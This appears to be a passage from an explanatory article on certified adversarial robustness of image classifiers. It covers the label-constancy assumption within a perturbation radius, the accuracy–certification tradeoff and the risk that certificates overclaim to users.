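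Mangal and colleagues also assume that the true label stays the same within the radius, citing evidence that images of different classes lie far apart in common datasets. Dong and colleagues cite the same finding, in which the separation is typically three to seven times the usual radius. But the distance between two natural photos does not determine the label of an edited photo between them. In the earlier study by Bartoldson and colleagues, edits within the usual radius changed the true label of nearly 3% of CIFAR-10 test photos. The assumption is safer at the much smaller radius of 0.14 that Mangal and colleagues use to compare networks.

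They also argue that accuracy, robustness and fast certification need not conflict. If the classes are far enough apart, some function classifies every input correctly, and a simple Lipschitz calculation gives its exact robust radius. The result does not show how to train such a network, and they acknowledge that it may need more capacity than an ordinary robust one. For now the tradeoff remains large. LipNeXt, the 2026 network described earlier, would refuse 28% of its correct answers on ImageNet at radius 0.14.

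The claim that certificates mislead people is harder to test with the marketplace's numbers. Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater" but offer no measurements of how users understand certificates. The studies they cite are about differential privacy, where researchers have begun to examine how explanations affect people's trust.

The risk is plausible, though. Mangal and colleagues state the limit on the attacker in the text around their theorem and in its proof, but in the theorem itself they write only that an answered input "is not an adversarial example". Anyone who copied that line into a product description would overclaim. The marketplace could measure the effect by showing its staff both versions of its claim and asking them which attacks the filter stops.
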